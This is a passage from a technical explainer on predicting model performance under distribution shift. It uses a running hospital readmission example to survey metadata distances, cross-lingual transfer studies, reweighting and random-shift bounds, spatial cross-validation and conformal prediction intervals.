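As the researchers added training tasks, both coverage and test scores rose. Coverage could not have fallen, because adding a task never moves the nearest one further away. The researchers did not check whether test tasks with better coverage had better scores, and comparing their four environments doesn't show a clear link either. Coverage rose most steeply in the battle game and a foraging game, but training on many tasks multiplied test scores by 3.2 in the battle game and only 1.3 in the foraging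 game. In a third game, where coverage soon levelled off, scores rose by a factor of 2.9. These ratios are only a rough guide because the starting scores differed.

The descriptors also omit details such as layout, so two warehouses with the same numbers of shelves and robots have a distance of 0 even if their shelves stand in different places. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail where tasks differ by abrupt changes in structure.

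One of their results does fit the theory well. Adding recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved scores on those tasks, but scores on new tasks levelled off. Adding more kinds of task helped much more. For the hospitals, the equivalent would be recruiting a fifth partner that resembles the new site instead of collecting another year of records from the existing four.

### Distances between languages

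The largest body of evidence on attribute distances comes from language technology. Many languages have too little labelled text to train a model, so developers train a model on one language, the source, and use it on another, the target. Linguists have described thousands of languages by their grammar, sounds, ancestry and location, so developers can compute the distance between two languages without any text.

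*ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps with another. It found that the benefit was larger for languages that shared a script or a family, and that script had the stronger effect. When two languages shared neither, the benefit in one direction poorly predicted the benefit in the other. A symmetric distance can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

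In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these measurements for the 552 ordered pairs of 24 languages. They held out one language at a time and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured benefit.

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One overall similarity score | 0.04 |
| Linear model with similarity, script, ancestry and geography | 0.16 |
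| Random forest with five general fields, such as script and size of Wikipedia | 0.62 |
| Random forest with 387 language features | 0.71 |

The similarity score, which many teams would compute first, was useless here. The random forests, which combine many decision trees, did better partly because their inputs described each language as well as the differences between them, so they could learn that some languages are good sources for almost any target. When both languages in a pair were new, the correlation for the 387 features fell to about 0.41, or 17% of the variation. The 0.71 is also somewhat inflated, since it dropped to 0.58 when Harmsen and colleagues chose the model's settings without using the held-out language. They also could not show statistically that the 387 features did better than the five general fields.

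A single well-chosen feature gave a correlation of 0.47. The features overlap so much that Harmsen and colleagues think they mostly encode one coarse signal, so there can be far more fields than dimensions that matter.

The best distance measure depends on the task, as Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) found with 263 languages and three tasks in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports that transfer was associated most strongly with similarity in syntax, less strongly with similarity in sound patterns, and not significantly with similarity in the set of sounds. Shared ancestry is not enough to measure distance. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), languages were grouped by how well interventions on a model carried over between them,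 and those from the same family often did not cluster tightly. In *Modality Matching Matters*, Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) found that refining a type of distance improved transfer only when that type was relevant to the task, but their average of several distances helped in most tasks.

*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering ten tasks. Each method picks one source language for each target language. The method's loss is the percentage by which the resulting score falls below the score from the best source. These are the average losses on four of the tasks for XLM-R, a multilingual language model.

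| How the source is chosen | Topics (SIB-200) | Topics (Taxi1500) | Parts of speech | Names in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest ancestry | 23.9 | 63.1 | 22.2 | 18.2 |
| Closest on the map | 31.4 | 39.1 | 26.9 | 16.4 |
| Average of six distances | 27.9 | 29.9 | 15.7 | 13.4 |
| Model trained on past transfer scores | 24.9 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| Always English | 13.0 | 44.9 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

Ancestry was the best single distance for one topic task and the worst for the other, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a distance will work on another. An equal-weight average of six distances was more consistent and needed no training. The trained model was much better on Taxi1500, but it requires measured transfer scores for the same task.

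Distances also did worst for languages with little data, where people need them most. For XLM-R, the loss from averaged distances was about 16 points higher for these languages than for those with plenty of data. The trained model had no such gap. Ng and colleagues recommend the trained model where past scores exist and averaged distances otherwise.

The hospitals fall in between, with past scores from only four sites. Equal weights on a few scaled attributes are safer for them, though they could consider learned weights if more hospitals joined. The distance will probably also help them less than these results suggest, because choosing the best source language only requires ranking the candidates correctly, whereas a forecast for 2027 also requires knowing how many points accuracy falls per unit of distance.

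## Using known population differences to bound the unseen shift

Planners often know the age, sex, education and income of a population long before anyone records its outcomes. A metadata distance uses these figures only to find which past environments are near, but two other approaches make further use of them. The first, reweighting, assumes that the known differences explain the whole shift. The second assumes only that a larger visible shift tends to go with a larger hidden one. The visible shift is the change in recorded characteristics such as age, and the hidden shift is the conditional shift that remains among people who match on those characteristics.

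### What reweighting leaves out

Suppose the readmission model is wrong on 20% of training patients, and the fifth hospital expects more patients over 80. The hospitals can give older patients' records more weight until the training mix matches the expected one, then recalculate the error rate, which might come to 21%. Entropy balancing does this reweighting using only published averages for the new population. It chooses the most even weights that reproduce those averages.

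The 21% is right only if patients with the same recorded characteristics are equally hard to predict in both places. Researchers who apply medical trial results to new populations make a similar assumption. According to *Generalizing Causal Effects from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations*, the usual method requires data on every characteristic that both differs between the populations and changes the treatment's effect.

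In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) predicted incomes in Texas and Washington with a model trained on Californian records, then added records from Puerto Rico to the training data. The error stayed low throughout when they gave all records from the same state or territory a single weight, but not when they weighted each record by how typical its inputs were of the target state. A likely reason is that a Puerto Rican record can have inputs that are all typical of Texas but a different income.

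### The evidence from 680 replication studies

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested both approaches on two projects in which many research groups ran the same psychology experiments. The Pipeline project supplied 140 studies and Many Labs 1 supplied 540, together covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis, Jin et al. took pairs of sites and tried to predict the result at one site from its participants' characteristics and the full data from the other site.

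Each result is the average over participants of a quantity φ, such as one person's contribution to the difference between the treated and untreated groups. P is the source site, Q is the target site, and φ_P(X) is the average of φ at the source among people with characteristics X. The difference between the two sites' results splits into two parts, as the change in loss did earlier. Reweighting can correct the first part, E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]. The second part, E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)], comes from the hidden shift.

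These raw terms are hard to compare because they depend on units. A hidden shift in length of stay is 24 times larger in hours than in days, although the patients are the same. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the second part by the standard deviation, at the source, of what the characteristics leave unexplained:

hidden shift = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)).

Treating the first part in the same way would mean dividing by the standard deviation of φ_P(X). That is close to zero when the characteristics barely predict the outcome, so the result would be unstable. The researchers instead measure how far the L characteristics themselves have moved:

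visible shift = √( (1/L) Σ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ) ).

With these two measures, the hidden shift was smaller than the visible one for most pairs of sites, and pairs with a larger hidden shift tended to have a larger visible one too. This pattern is harder to see with other versions of the measures.

The visible shift is easy to estimate from metadata because it requires only averages from the new site. For the fifth hospital, the estimate might look like this.

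| Characteristic | Share in training | Expected share | Standard deviation in training | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 20% | 26% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Female | 50% | 52% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | 50% | 45% | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The visible shift is the square root of the average squared difference, or 0.107. At an error rate of 20%, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no error is 0.40, and age, sex and insurance probably explain little of that. If the hidden shift is no larger than the visible one, the error rate should be within 4.3 points (0.107 × 0.40) of the reweighted 21%.

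Jin and colleagues compared intervals built this way with the alternatives, all meant to contain the target site's result 95% of the time.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| No shift | Contained the result too rarely |
| Visible shift only | Still too rarely, with both adjustment methods |
| Worst case within a fixed limit | Wider than the intervals in the next row |
| Hidden shift no larger than the visible one | High coverage |
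| Ratio of hidden to visible shift taken from other hypotheses at the same sites | Coverage close to 95%, with much narrower intervals |

Reweighting didn't reliably bring the source estimate closer to the target's result, so the improvement came from putting wider intervals around the same kind of estimate. The worst-case method considers every distribution within a certain divergence of the reweighted source. Jin and colleagues set that limit using outcomes from all the sites, which nobody would have in practice, and the method's intervals were still wider than those based on known population differences.

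Outside such a test, someone has to choose the limit on the unseen shift. *Omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) calculates worst-case performance from an assumed strength for the omitted variables. The visible shift could be used to set that strength, if it tracks the unseen shift.

### Why many small changes link the two shifts

Replication teams follow the same protocol, so Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggest that the teams' data differ because of many small, unintended errors that affect every part of the distribution. Their random-shift model represents these errors directly.

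Suppose the population consists of m equally common kinds of patient, defined so finely that a patient's kind determines everything about them, including what nobody records. Each kind j has an independent positive weight W_j, with mean 1 and variance Var(W). The new population contains each kind in proportion to its weight.

Now take any quantity f, with value f_j for kind j, and subtract its average so that it has mean 0. For large m, its average in the new population is close to

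(1/m) Σ W_j f_j.

The weights are independent, so the variance of this sum is Var(W)/m² times Σ f_j², which equals (Var(W)/m) · Var(f). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of f leaves a typical size of

δ = √(Var(W)/m).

This formula does not depend on f, which could be age or the part of the model's error that age, sex and insurance leave unexplained. If there are 400 kinds of patient, and each is equally likely to have a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, δ is √(0.25/400), or 0.025. The share of women has a standard deviation of 0.50, so it typically moves by about 1.3 percentage points. The unexplained error has a standard deviation of 0.40, so it typically moves by 1 point.

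The visible differences and the hidden shift are related only in size. The unexplained error is uncorrelated with the recorded characteristics by construction, so a rise in the share of over-80s doesn't show whether the hidden shift will help or hurt. Each visible difference is a random draw that can be used to estimate δ, and the hidden shift is another draw of the same typical size.

If the hidden shift is as strong as the visible ones, the characteristics are uncorrelated, and sampling error is negligible, then the ratio of hidden to visible shift follows Student's t distribution with L degrees of freedom, where L is the number of characteristics. With three characteristics, the hidden shift is smaller than the visible one only 61% of the time, which is less reassuring than the replication results. Even with very many characteristics, the figure is only 68%. To reach 95% with three characteristics,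 the hospitals would have to multiply the visible shift by 3.2, which would increase their margin from 4.3 points to 13.6.

The experiments probably did better partly because researchers assigned treatments at random. Random assignment adds variation to φ that isn't affected by differences between populations, which makes the standardised hidden shift smaller. In the extreme case, a treatment that raises everyone's score by the same amount has the same average effect in any population. A readmission model doesn't benefit from random assignment, so the hospitals should not assume a ratio of 1 just because it held in psychology experiments.

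The model also gives the hidden shift within a group. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that the average outcome in a group A typically moves by

δ · sd(Y | A) / √P(A),

so smaller groups move more. Take δ as 0.107. If 15% of all patients return, the overall readmission rate typically shifts by 3.8 points. If over-80s are a fifth of patients and 25% of them return, their rate typically shifts by about 10.

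### Changes with a direction

The random-shift model treats equally common events alike. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) introduces this symmetry to exclude perturbations that change a distribution in only one particular way. *Calibrated inference* (2022) shows that the symmetry reduces a shift with unlimited unknowns to a single number, δ. Policies, software updates and new definitions usually change one particular thing, so the model usually excludes the shifts they cause.

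Suppose that a tenth of patients have a condition that gets a new diagnostic code in 2027. The model has never seen the code, and its error rate for these patients rises from 20% to 60%. The overall error rate rises from 20% to 24%, but the mix of age, sex and insurance among patients stays the same. With two samples of 5,000 patients, chance differences alone would produce a visible shift of about 0.02. This gives a margin of 0.8 points, while the true rise is 4 points.

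Adding the old code to the list of characteristics would help. Its share falls from 10% to 0, a standardised difference of 0.33. Averaging this with three unchanged characteristics gives a visible shift of 0.17 and a margin of 6.7 points, which is enough in this case, but only by luck. The new code can't be added because it has no variance in training. Jin and colleagues' approach applies only where everything in the target population already occurs in the source.

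Version B of the fifth hospital is even worse, because the error rate rises by 16 points while the visible shift is zero no matter which characteristics are listed.

Real populations can come close to this. In the census comparison of California with Puerto Rico, differences in the shares of the four race and sex groups give a visible shift of roughly 0.1. Those shares leave 26 percentage points of the income difference unexplained. Dividing 0.26 by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, gives a hidden shift of at least 0.52, about five times the visible one.

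Jin and colleagues' evidence comes from studies in which nobody manipulated the populations, and they warn that a researcher who chooses whom to recruit can change the visible characteristics much more than the hidden ones. If a hospital starts admitting patients from a large retirement home, for example, its age mix changes sharply and the bound becomes needlessly wide. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) allows for this in a model for predicting how asylum seekers fare after resettlement. The model lets the inputs shift in any way and treats only the relation between inputs and outcomes as random, so the visible shift carries no information about the hidden one.

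Recruitment that makes populations match is more dangerous. A study that fills quotas for age and sex will have almost no visible shift, whatever its participants are like in other respects. Likewise, if a hospital group picks its next site because the local population resembles its own, that choice will make the bound narrow, even if the unseen shift is large.

### Testing whether a shift looks random

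The model makes a prediction that data can contradict, which is that all standardised differences should look like draws from one bell curve. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, check this as follows:

1. Combine the recorded variables, including the outcome, into new ones that are uncorrelated in the source data and have variance 1.
2. For each, divide the difference between the source and target averages by √(1/n_s + 1/n_t), where n_s and n_t are the sample sizes.
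3. Plot the sorted results against the values expected from a standard normal distribution.

Without a shift, the points lie on the standard line. A random shift gives a steeper straight line, because all the differences grow by a similar factor. An S-shaped curve means the largest differences are out of proportion to the rest, as would happen if something specific had changed.

Daily sales at ten stores gave roughly straight, steeper lines. For blood lead levels in NHANES, an American health survey, comparing 2001 with 2005 showed almost no shift, but comparing 1999 with 2015 and with 2017 gave pronounced S-curves. Medicare payments in California and the Midwest were in between. There are few examples here, but the failures over long gaps are what one would expect if policies and habits drift in a particular direction. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*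 (2025) extends random shifts to time by letting each period's weights depend on earlier ones, and describes the underlying assumption as strong.

Three demographic averages are too few for such a plot, so the hospitals would first have to collect more characteristics. They can also plot pairs of past hospital-years, with outcomes included. A change in one field, such as the count of emergency visits, should stand out from the rest.

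Zhang and Rothenhäusler also use the strength of the shift to decide how far to trust reweighting. They had averages for subgroups of the target population, including average outcomes, and used them to correct a model trained elsewhere. Under the random-shift model, entropy balancing amounts to making the full correction in large samples. The best correction is only a fraction of it:

γ = (1/n_s + δ²) / (1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t).

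With 1,000 source records and δ = 0.1, the fraction is 90% if the target averages come from 800 people and 10% if they come from 10 people. Their method, SAGE, estimates δ from the averages themselves. These are its mean squared errors for lead levels, averaged over 15 pairs of years at least a decade apart.

| Method | Averages from 800 people | Averages from 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.107 | 0.107 |
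| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |

Reweighting helped on average here, though for some pairs of years it did worse than no correction. In the store data, reweighting matched or beat SAGE for three of the nine target stores. Zhang and Rothenhäusler applied a version of SAGE to a neural network trained on Californian Medicare payments. This cut the error by about 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin but made almost no difference in Indiana and Missouri.

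SAGE worked even where the plots departed from the random-shift model, but its target averages included the outcome, so this doesn't show that demographics alone can predict a hidden shift. For the fifth hospital, the equivalent would be readmission rates by age group for the district it will serve. If a health authority publishes these rates, they are more useful than another demographic field because they directly reflect some of the hidden shift.

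Without them, the hospitals can still use their own records to find out how large the hidden shift has been relative to the visible one. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air, measures the visible (covariate) shift by how accurately a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs. It measures the hidden (conditional) shift by the rise in error that remains after reweighting the test data. The four hospitals could do the same for pairs of hospital-years, using Jin and colleagues' standardised measures to make the two shifts comparable.

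## Testing the proxy on past environments

The hospitals have labels for every past environment, so they can test a metadata distance before relying on it. They treat each past environment in turn as the new one, forecast the performance drop from its metadata, and compare the forecast with the drop they measure.

### The leave-environments-out test

1. Choose the model, the score and the distance, and decide how large an error in the forecast would be acceptable.
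2. Hold out one whole environment. Train the model on the others, but set aside some of their records for scoring.
3. Compute the metadata distance from the held-out environment to the training environments, using only fields that the team would have known before any data arrived.
4. Measure the drop, which is the score on the records set aside minus the score on the held-out environment.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every environment has had a turn.
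6. Fit a straight line, or another simple curve, to the drops as a function of distance. Forecast each environment's drop from a line fitted to the others.
7. Check whether more distant environments have larger drops, how far off the forecasts are on average, and how large the worst drop is at each distance.
8. Make the same forecasts with a baseline that ignores metadata, such as the average drop in the other environments.

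If the team fits the weights of the distance to past drops, it has to refit them in every round without the held-out environment. Otherwise, the drop in that environment influences the forecast of that drop.

The four hospitals should hold out all of one hospital's years together. If they hold out only hospital 3's records from 2023, the training data still includes its records from 2022 and 2024. The model will have no training records from the fifth hospital, so a drop measured this way will probably be smaller than the drop there.

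*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) provides free software for part of this work. The software trains a model on each site or period, tests it on the others and plots the scores as a heatmap, much like a drift matrix. It computes distances from the data, so a team has to add the metadata distances itself.

### An example with eight hospitals

Suppose four more hospitals join the original four, and the group runs the test on its 2024 records, treating each hospital as one environment. The distance is between the held-out hospital's scaled metadata and the average for the other seven. All the numbers are invented, and the drops and forecasts are in percentage points.

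| Hospital | Distance | Measured drop | Forecast from distance | Forecast from average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 1 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| Q | 0.2 | 10 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| R | 0.3 | 5 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| S | 0.4 | 8 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| T | 0.5 | 10 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| U | 0.6 | 13 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| V | 0.7 | 14 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| W | 0.8 | 17 | 15.9 | 8.7 |

The correlation between distance and drop is 0.90, both for the raw values and for their ranks. Forecasts based on the distance are off by 2.1 points on average, compared with 4.4 for the baseline. On these results alone, a team would probably accept the distance as a proxy.

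The proxy fails on Hospital Q, which has the second-smallest distance but lost 10 points when the forecast was 3.2. The baseline, which used no information about Q, predicted this drop almost exactly. The correlation stays high because the other seven hospitals lie close to a line. For a new hospital at a distance of 0.25, the line through all eight points predicts a drop of 6 points, even though Q lost 10 at a smaller distance.

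Suppose the group investigates and finds that Q counts emergency visits differently. The group can add the counting rule to the metadata, but it can't use the test to determine how much weight the rule should have, because no other hospital shares Q's rule. If the new distance then fits Q better, that isn't evidence that it works, since the group chose to add the rule after looking at Q.

### Why 28 pairs are not 28 independent results

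Eight points are not many, so the group might instead train on one hospital at a time and test on each of the others. That gives 28 pairs, but each hospital appears in seven of them. Q's counting rule could cause a large drop in all seven of its pairs, so a single cause would look like seven separate failures.

Suppose the drop for hospitals i and j, averaged over the two directions, is

drop_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

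where μ is the overall average, a_i and a_j are the hospitals' own peculiarities, with variance σ_a², and e_ij is specific to the pair, with variance σ_e². With n hospitals, the variance of the average drop is

4σ_a²/n + 2σ_e²/(n(n − 1)).

Eight hospitals form 28 pairs, and each hospital contributes variance σ_a² to every pair it belongs to. If there are no pair-specific differences, a single pair has variance 2σ_a² and the average over all 28 has variance σ_a²/2. The 28 pairs are then only as informative as four independent pairs, which is also the number that eight hospitals can form without sharing a member. If pair-specific differences make up half of a single pair's variance, the 28 pairs are as informative as seven independent ones.

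Shared members can also flatter a correlation, as Harmsen and colleagues' result for language pairs showed when it weakened once both languages were new.

To test whether a correlation across pairs could be due to chance, the group can shuffle the metadata among whole hospitals, recompute every distance, and count how often the shuffled metadata does as well as the real metadata. The original four hospitals have only 24 possible arrangements, so useless metadata would still have a 1 in 24 chance of producing a perfect result.

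The eight leave-one-out results aren't fully independent either, because any two of the training sets share six hospitals. Even if the results were independent, the slope would be uncertain. The fitted line rises by 1.9 points for each 0.1 of distance, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.8.

### Testing as far away as deployment

Testing a model on environments close to its training data only measures how well it performs on similar environments. The fifth hospital will be both a new site and three years past the last training records, so the test should include both changes. The hospitals could train a model on data from three of them up to 2021 and test it on the fourth in 2024. Holding out each hospital in turn, and repeating this with training data that ends in 2019 or 2020 and a test three years later, gives 12 tests in all, though these share hospitals and years.

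Sometimes no past environment is as far from the training data as the new one. If the new hospital is at a distance of 1.0 and the farthest tested one is at 0.8, the group can test extrapolation on the hospitals it has already measured. A line fitted to the five nearest hospitals, P to T, predicts drops of 11.6, 13.2 and 14.8 points for U, V and W. The measured drops were 13, 14 and 17 points, so all three forecasts were too low, by up to 2.2 points. This gives the group reason to expect a forecast at 1.0 to be too low as well, but the group can't tell by how much. It can report the drops it measured up to 0.8 and should label anything beyond that as an assumption.

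Past environments must also include the kind of change expected in deployment. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) uses past environments to learn which inputs a model should rely on in a new one, based on summaries of the new environment's unlabelled inputs. In the paper's example, one input stands in for an unobserved cause of the outcome. Using that input improves predictions when the cause shifts, but worsens them when the input becomes noisy enough. The method therefore needs some past environments in which the input became unreliable.

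### Maps that fail at a distance

Environmental mapping has the most developed version of this test. Researchers measure a quantity, such as the weight of living trees per hectare, at scattered places. They train a model on satellite and climate data for those places, then use it to predict values for the rest of the map, where the same inputs are available and only the labels are missing. They usually test the model with cross-validation, which divides the measured points into groups called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others.

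In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) mapped forest biomass in central Africa from inventories covering 11.8 million trees. With random cross-validation folds, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53). With 44 folds made of neighbouring points, it accounted for only 14%, and its typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the training average everywhere.

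They then tested 1,000 points one at a time, each time removing all training points within a chosen radius. R² was 0.50 with no points removed, about 0.15 at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. A second baseline, a model given only each point's coordinates, did about as well as the full model at every radius. The full model was apparently using the satellite and climate data as a stand-in for location and predicting something close to the biomass of neighbouring points, which helps explain why R² fell when those neighbours were removed.

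Random folds leave a test point's neighbours in the training data, just as holding out one hospital-year leaves the hospital's other years there. The recent paper *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest has turned Africa’s forests* maps biomass across the continent and reports an R² of 0.85 against laser measurements from aircraft, but warns that this may be too optimistic because the test areas are close to the training data.

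### The objection that spatial tests are too pessimistic

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that spatially separating test points from training points can make the task harder than the real one. If measurements are spread evenly over a map, most places the model must predict are close to a measurement. Removing all nearby measurements from the training data tests the model on a problem it will rarely face.

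Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth and drew 500 samples of 500 points under each of three sampling designs. Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the points were evenly or randomly spread, but underestimated the error when the points were clustered. Both kinds of spatial test overestimated the error in all three designs. The researchers recommend checking a map against new measurements at randomly chosen places, which gives an unbiased estimate even if some of those places are near training points. This is sound advice for a map, but the hospitals can't follow it because they can't yet sample patients from 2027.

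Spatial tests can also underestimate error. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) compared five tests on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe. When the samples left whole regions unmeasured, spatial folds came closest to the true error, though they slightly underestimated it for biomass. The other four tests were mostly far too optimistic. Leaving out a measured region gives a good estimate of the error in an unmeasured one only if the two are about equally hard to predict.

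### Matching the test to the prediction task

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because the right separation depends on how far the predictions have to reach. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, choose the folds accordingly. Their method, k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching, works like this:

1. For every place on the map that needs a prediction, find the distance to the nearest training point.
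2. If the training points are not clustered relative to those places, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, divide the training points into folds in many ways, from a few large clusters to many small ones.
4. For each division, find the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds.
5. Choose the division whose distances best match those from step 1.

The mismatch, W, is the area between the cumulative curves of the two sets of distances. For example, if three held-out points are 5, 10 and 15 km from the nearest training point and three places on the map are 20, 40 and 60 km away, W is the average gap, (15 + 30 + 45)/3 = 30 km.

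In simulations of the Iberian Peninsula, W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how wrong the accuracy estimates were. In a second simulation covering Europe, it explained only 28%, so matching distances in kilometres isn't always enough. Matching them may also be impossible when the model is applied to an entirely new area, because no two training points are as far apart as the new locations are from the training data.

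This is the fifth hospital's situation, and the newest results for it are discouraging. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) repeated the Amazon simulation with four designs, from randomly spread points to a completely separate region. Matched folds gave reliable estimates in the first three designs, but in the separate region, random, spatial and matched folds all underestimated the error. The hospitals therefore have less reason to worry about overly pessimistic estimates than someone filling gaps in a well-sampled map does.

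Another approach keeps the folds and reweights the results so that near and distant cases count in the proportions expected in deployment, as in the forecast from ward accuracies. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, match environmental conditions as well as distance. They remove training points around each test point to get enough distant test cases, but suggest keeping at least about 80% of the training sample. By that rule, the eight-hospital group could drop only one of its seven training hospitals in each round.

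The method has been applied to nitrogen dioxide levels in Germany, where half of the 503 monitoring stations stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, so ordinary tests gave too much weight to the hard cases. The weighted error estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than the unweighted ones. But the few rural stations had to represent most of the country, so the effective sample size was only 63. Weighting can't correct the estimate where past and deployment conditions don't overlap at all.

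### The area of applicability

Instead of estimating the error everywhere, a team can mark out where its estimate holds. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, call this the area of applicability and calculate it as follows:

1. Scale each input by its standard deviation in the training data and multiply it by its importance in the model.
2. For each new place, find the distance to the nearest training point in these scaled inputs, and divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
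3. Compute the same index for every training point, but measure to the nearest point in a different fold.
4. Set the limit at the 95th percentile of the training values. New places above it are outside the area.

Step 3 bases the area on the distances that the folds created, because the model has been tested only at those distances. In one simulation with 500 points in 50 clusters, random folds and folds that held out whole clusters both gave error estimates close to the true error inside their own areas. Random folds gave an estimate of 0.021 and a small area, where the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimate of 0.039 and a much larger area, where the true error was 0.043.

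Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile because it made the two errors agree on average across 972 simulations. In the example they describe most fully, the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. However, the outcome in these simulations was a clear function of the inputs, and the function was the same everywhere, so the simulations can't show that the method would detect conditional shift. Versions A and B of the fifth hospital would have the same index.

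The hospitals can apply the idea to metadata by accepting forecasts only within the distances they have tested. The exact limit matters when there are few environments. *waywiser* (2023), a software package, uses a later rule from Meyer and Pebesma, which sets the limit at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. For the eight distances in the example, the original rule gives a limit of about 0.77, while the later one gives 1.15, well beyond any tested distance. The largest tested distance, 0.8, is easier to defend as a limit.

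Several near neighbours also support a prediction better than one does, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the limit. Some map-makers now publish the area with their results, as in *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping*, so that users can see which predictions lack support.

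### Accepting, narrowing or rejecting a distance

A team should write down its criteria before it sees the results. These would be reasonable ones.

| Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accept | Forecasts clearly beat the baseline, no held-out environment lost much more than its forecast, and some were as far away as deployment will be |
| Narrow | The forecasts meet these criteria only up to a certain distance, or only for environments that the team can recognise in advance |
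| Reject | The baseline does as well, or an environment with similar metadata had an unacceptable drop that no available field explains |

Suppose the eight-hospital group had decided that a forecast could be at most 5 points too low. Hospital Q's was 6.8 points too low, so the group can't accept the distance without restrictions. It could use the distance only for hospitals within 0.8 that count emergency visits in the usual way. The forecasts for the other seven hospitals would then all be within 1 point, but this overstates how reliable the distance is, because the group chose the restriction after seeing the results. It should test the restricted version on hospitals it didn't use to choose the restriction. It also has to ask the new hospital how it counts emergency visits before using the distance there.

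The original four hospitals allow only a weaker test. One hospital with similar metadata and a large drop in performance would be enough to reject a distance, but four hospitals whose drops rank in the same order as their distances would be only modest evidence for it. If the distance is rejected, the average drop across the held-out hospitals can still serve as a forecast, with the largest drop reported beside it.

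## Setting prediction intervals and safety margins from the distance

Once a metadata distance has passed its tests, a team can use it to set a margin, such as the number of days by which a prediction may be wrong. If the team also knows how far apart the training and deployment distributions can be, it can guarantee how often errors will stay within that margin. The best-developed guarantees of this kind come from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set prediction intervals.

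### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the four hospitals also have a model that predicts, on admission, how many days a patient will stay. A prediction interval gives a range, such as 3 to 11 days, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with a version called split conformal prediction:

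1. Train the model on some of the records and set n others aside.
2. Compute the residual, the size of the model's error, for each record set aside.
3. Choose an allowed error rate α. Sort the residuals and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, the interval is the prediction plus or minus that residual.

With 99 records set aside and an error rate of 10%, the half-width is the 90th smallest residual. The interval then has at least 90% coverage on average, even if the model is poor, though a poor model will have wide intervals. This requires only that the new patient and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the half-width. With fewer than nine records, the position in step 3 is past the end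 of the list, so the interval is infinite.

A distribution shift breaks this condition. If errors in 2027 tend to be larger than those in the old records, the new residual will rank near the top more than one time in ten.

### Weighting the past errors

Barber and colleagues extend the method by giving each record a weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for records that should resemble the new case. In the basic version, the weights can't depend on the records' inputs or labels. Metadata such as dates and places satisfy this rule if the team knew them in advance. Steps 3 and 4 become:

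1. Divide every weight by 1 + Σw_i. The 1 is the new case's own weight. Its residual is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.
2. Sort the residuals and add up their scaled weights from the smallest residual upwards until the total reaches 1 − α.
3. Use the residual at that point as the half-width. If the total never reaches 1 − α, the interval is infinite.

In this invented example, the hospitals have 1,000 residuals from each of three years, and the model has been getting worse.

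| Year | Errors of 4 days or less | 5 days or less | 6 days or less | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90% | 94% | 97% | 0.25 |
| 2023 | 86% | 91% | 95% | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 82% | 88% | 93% | 1 |

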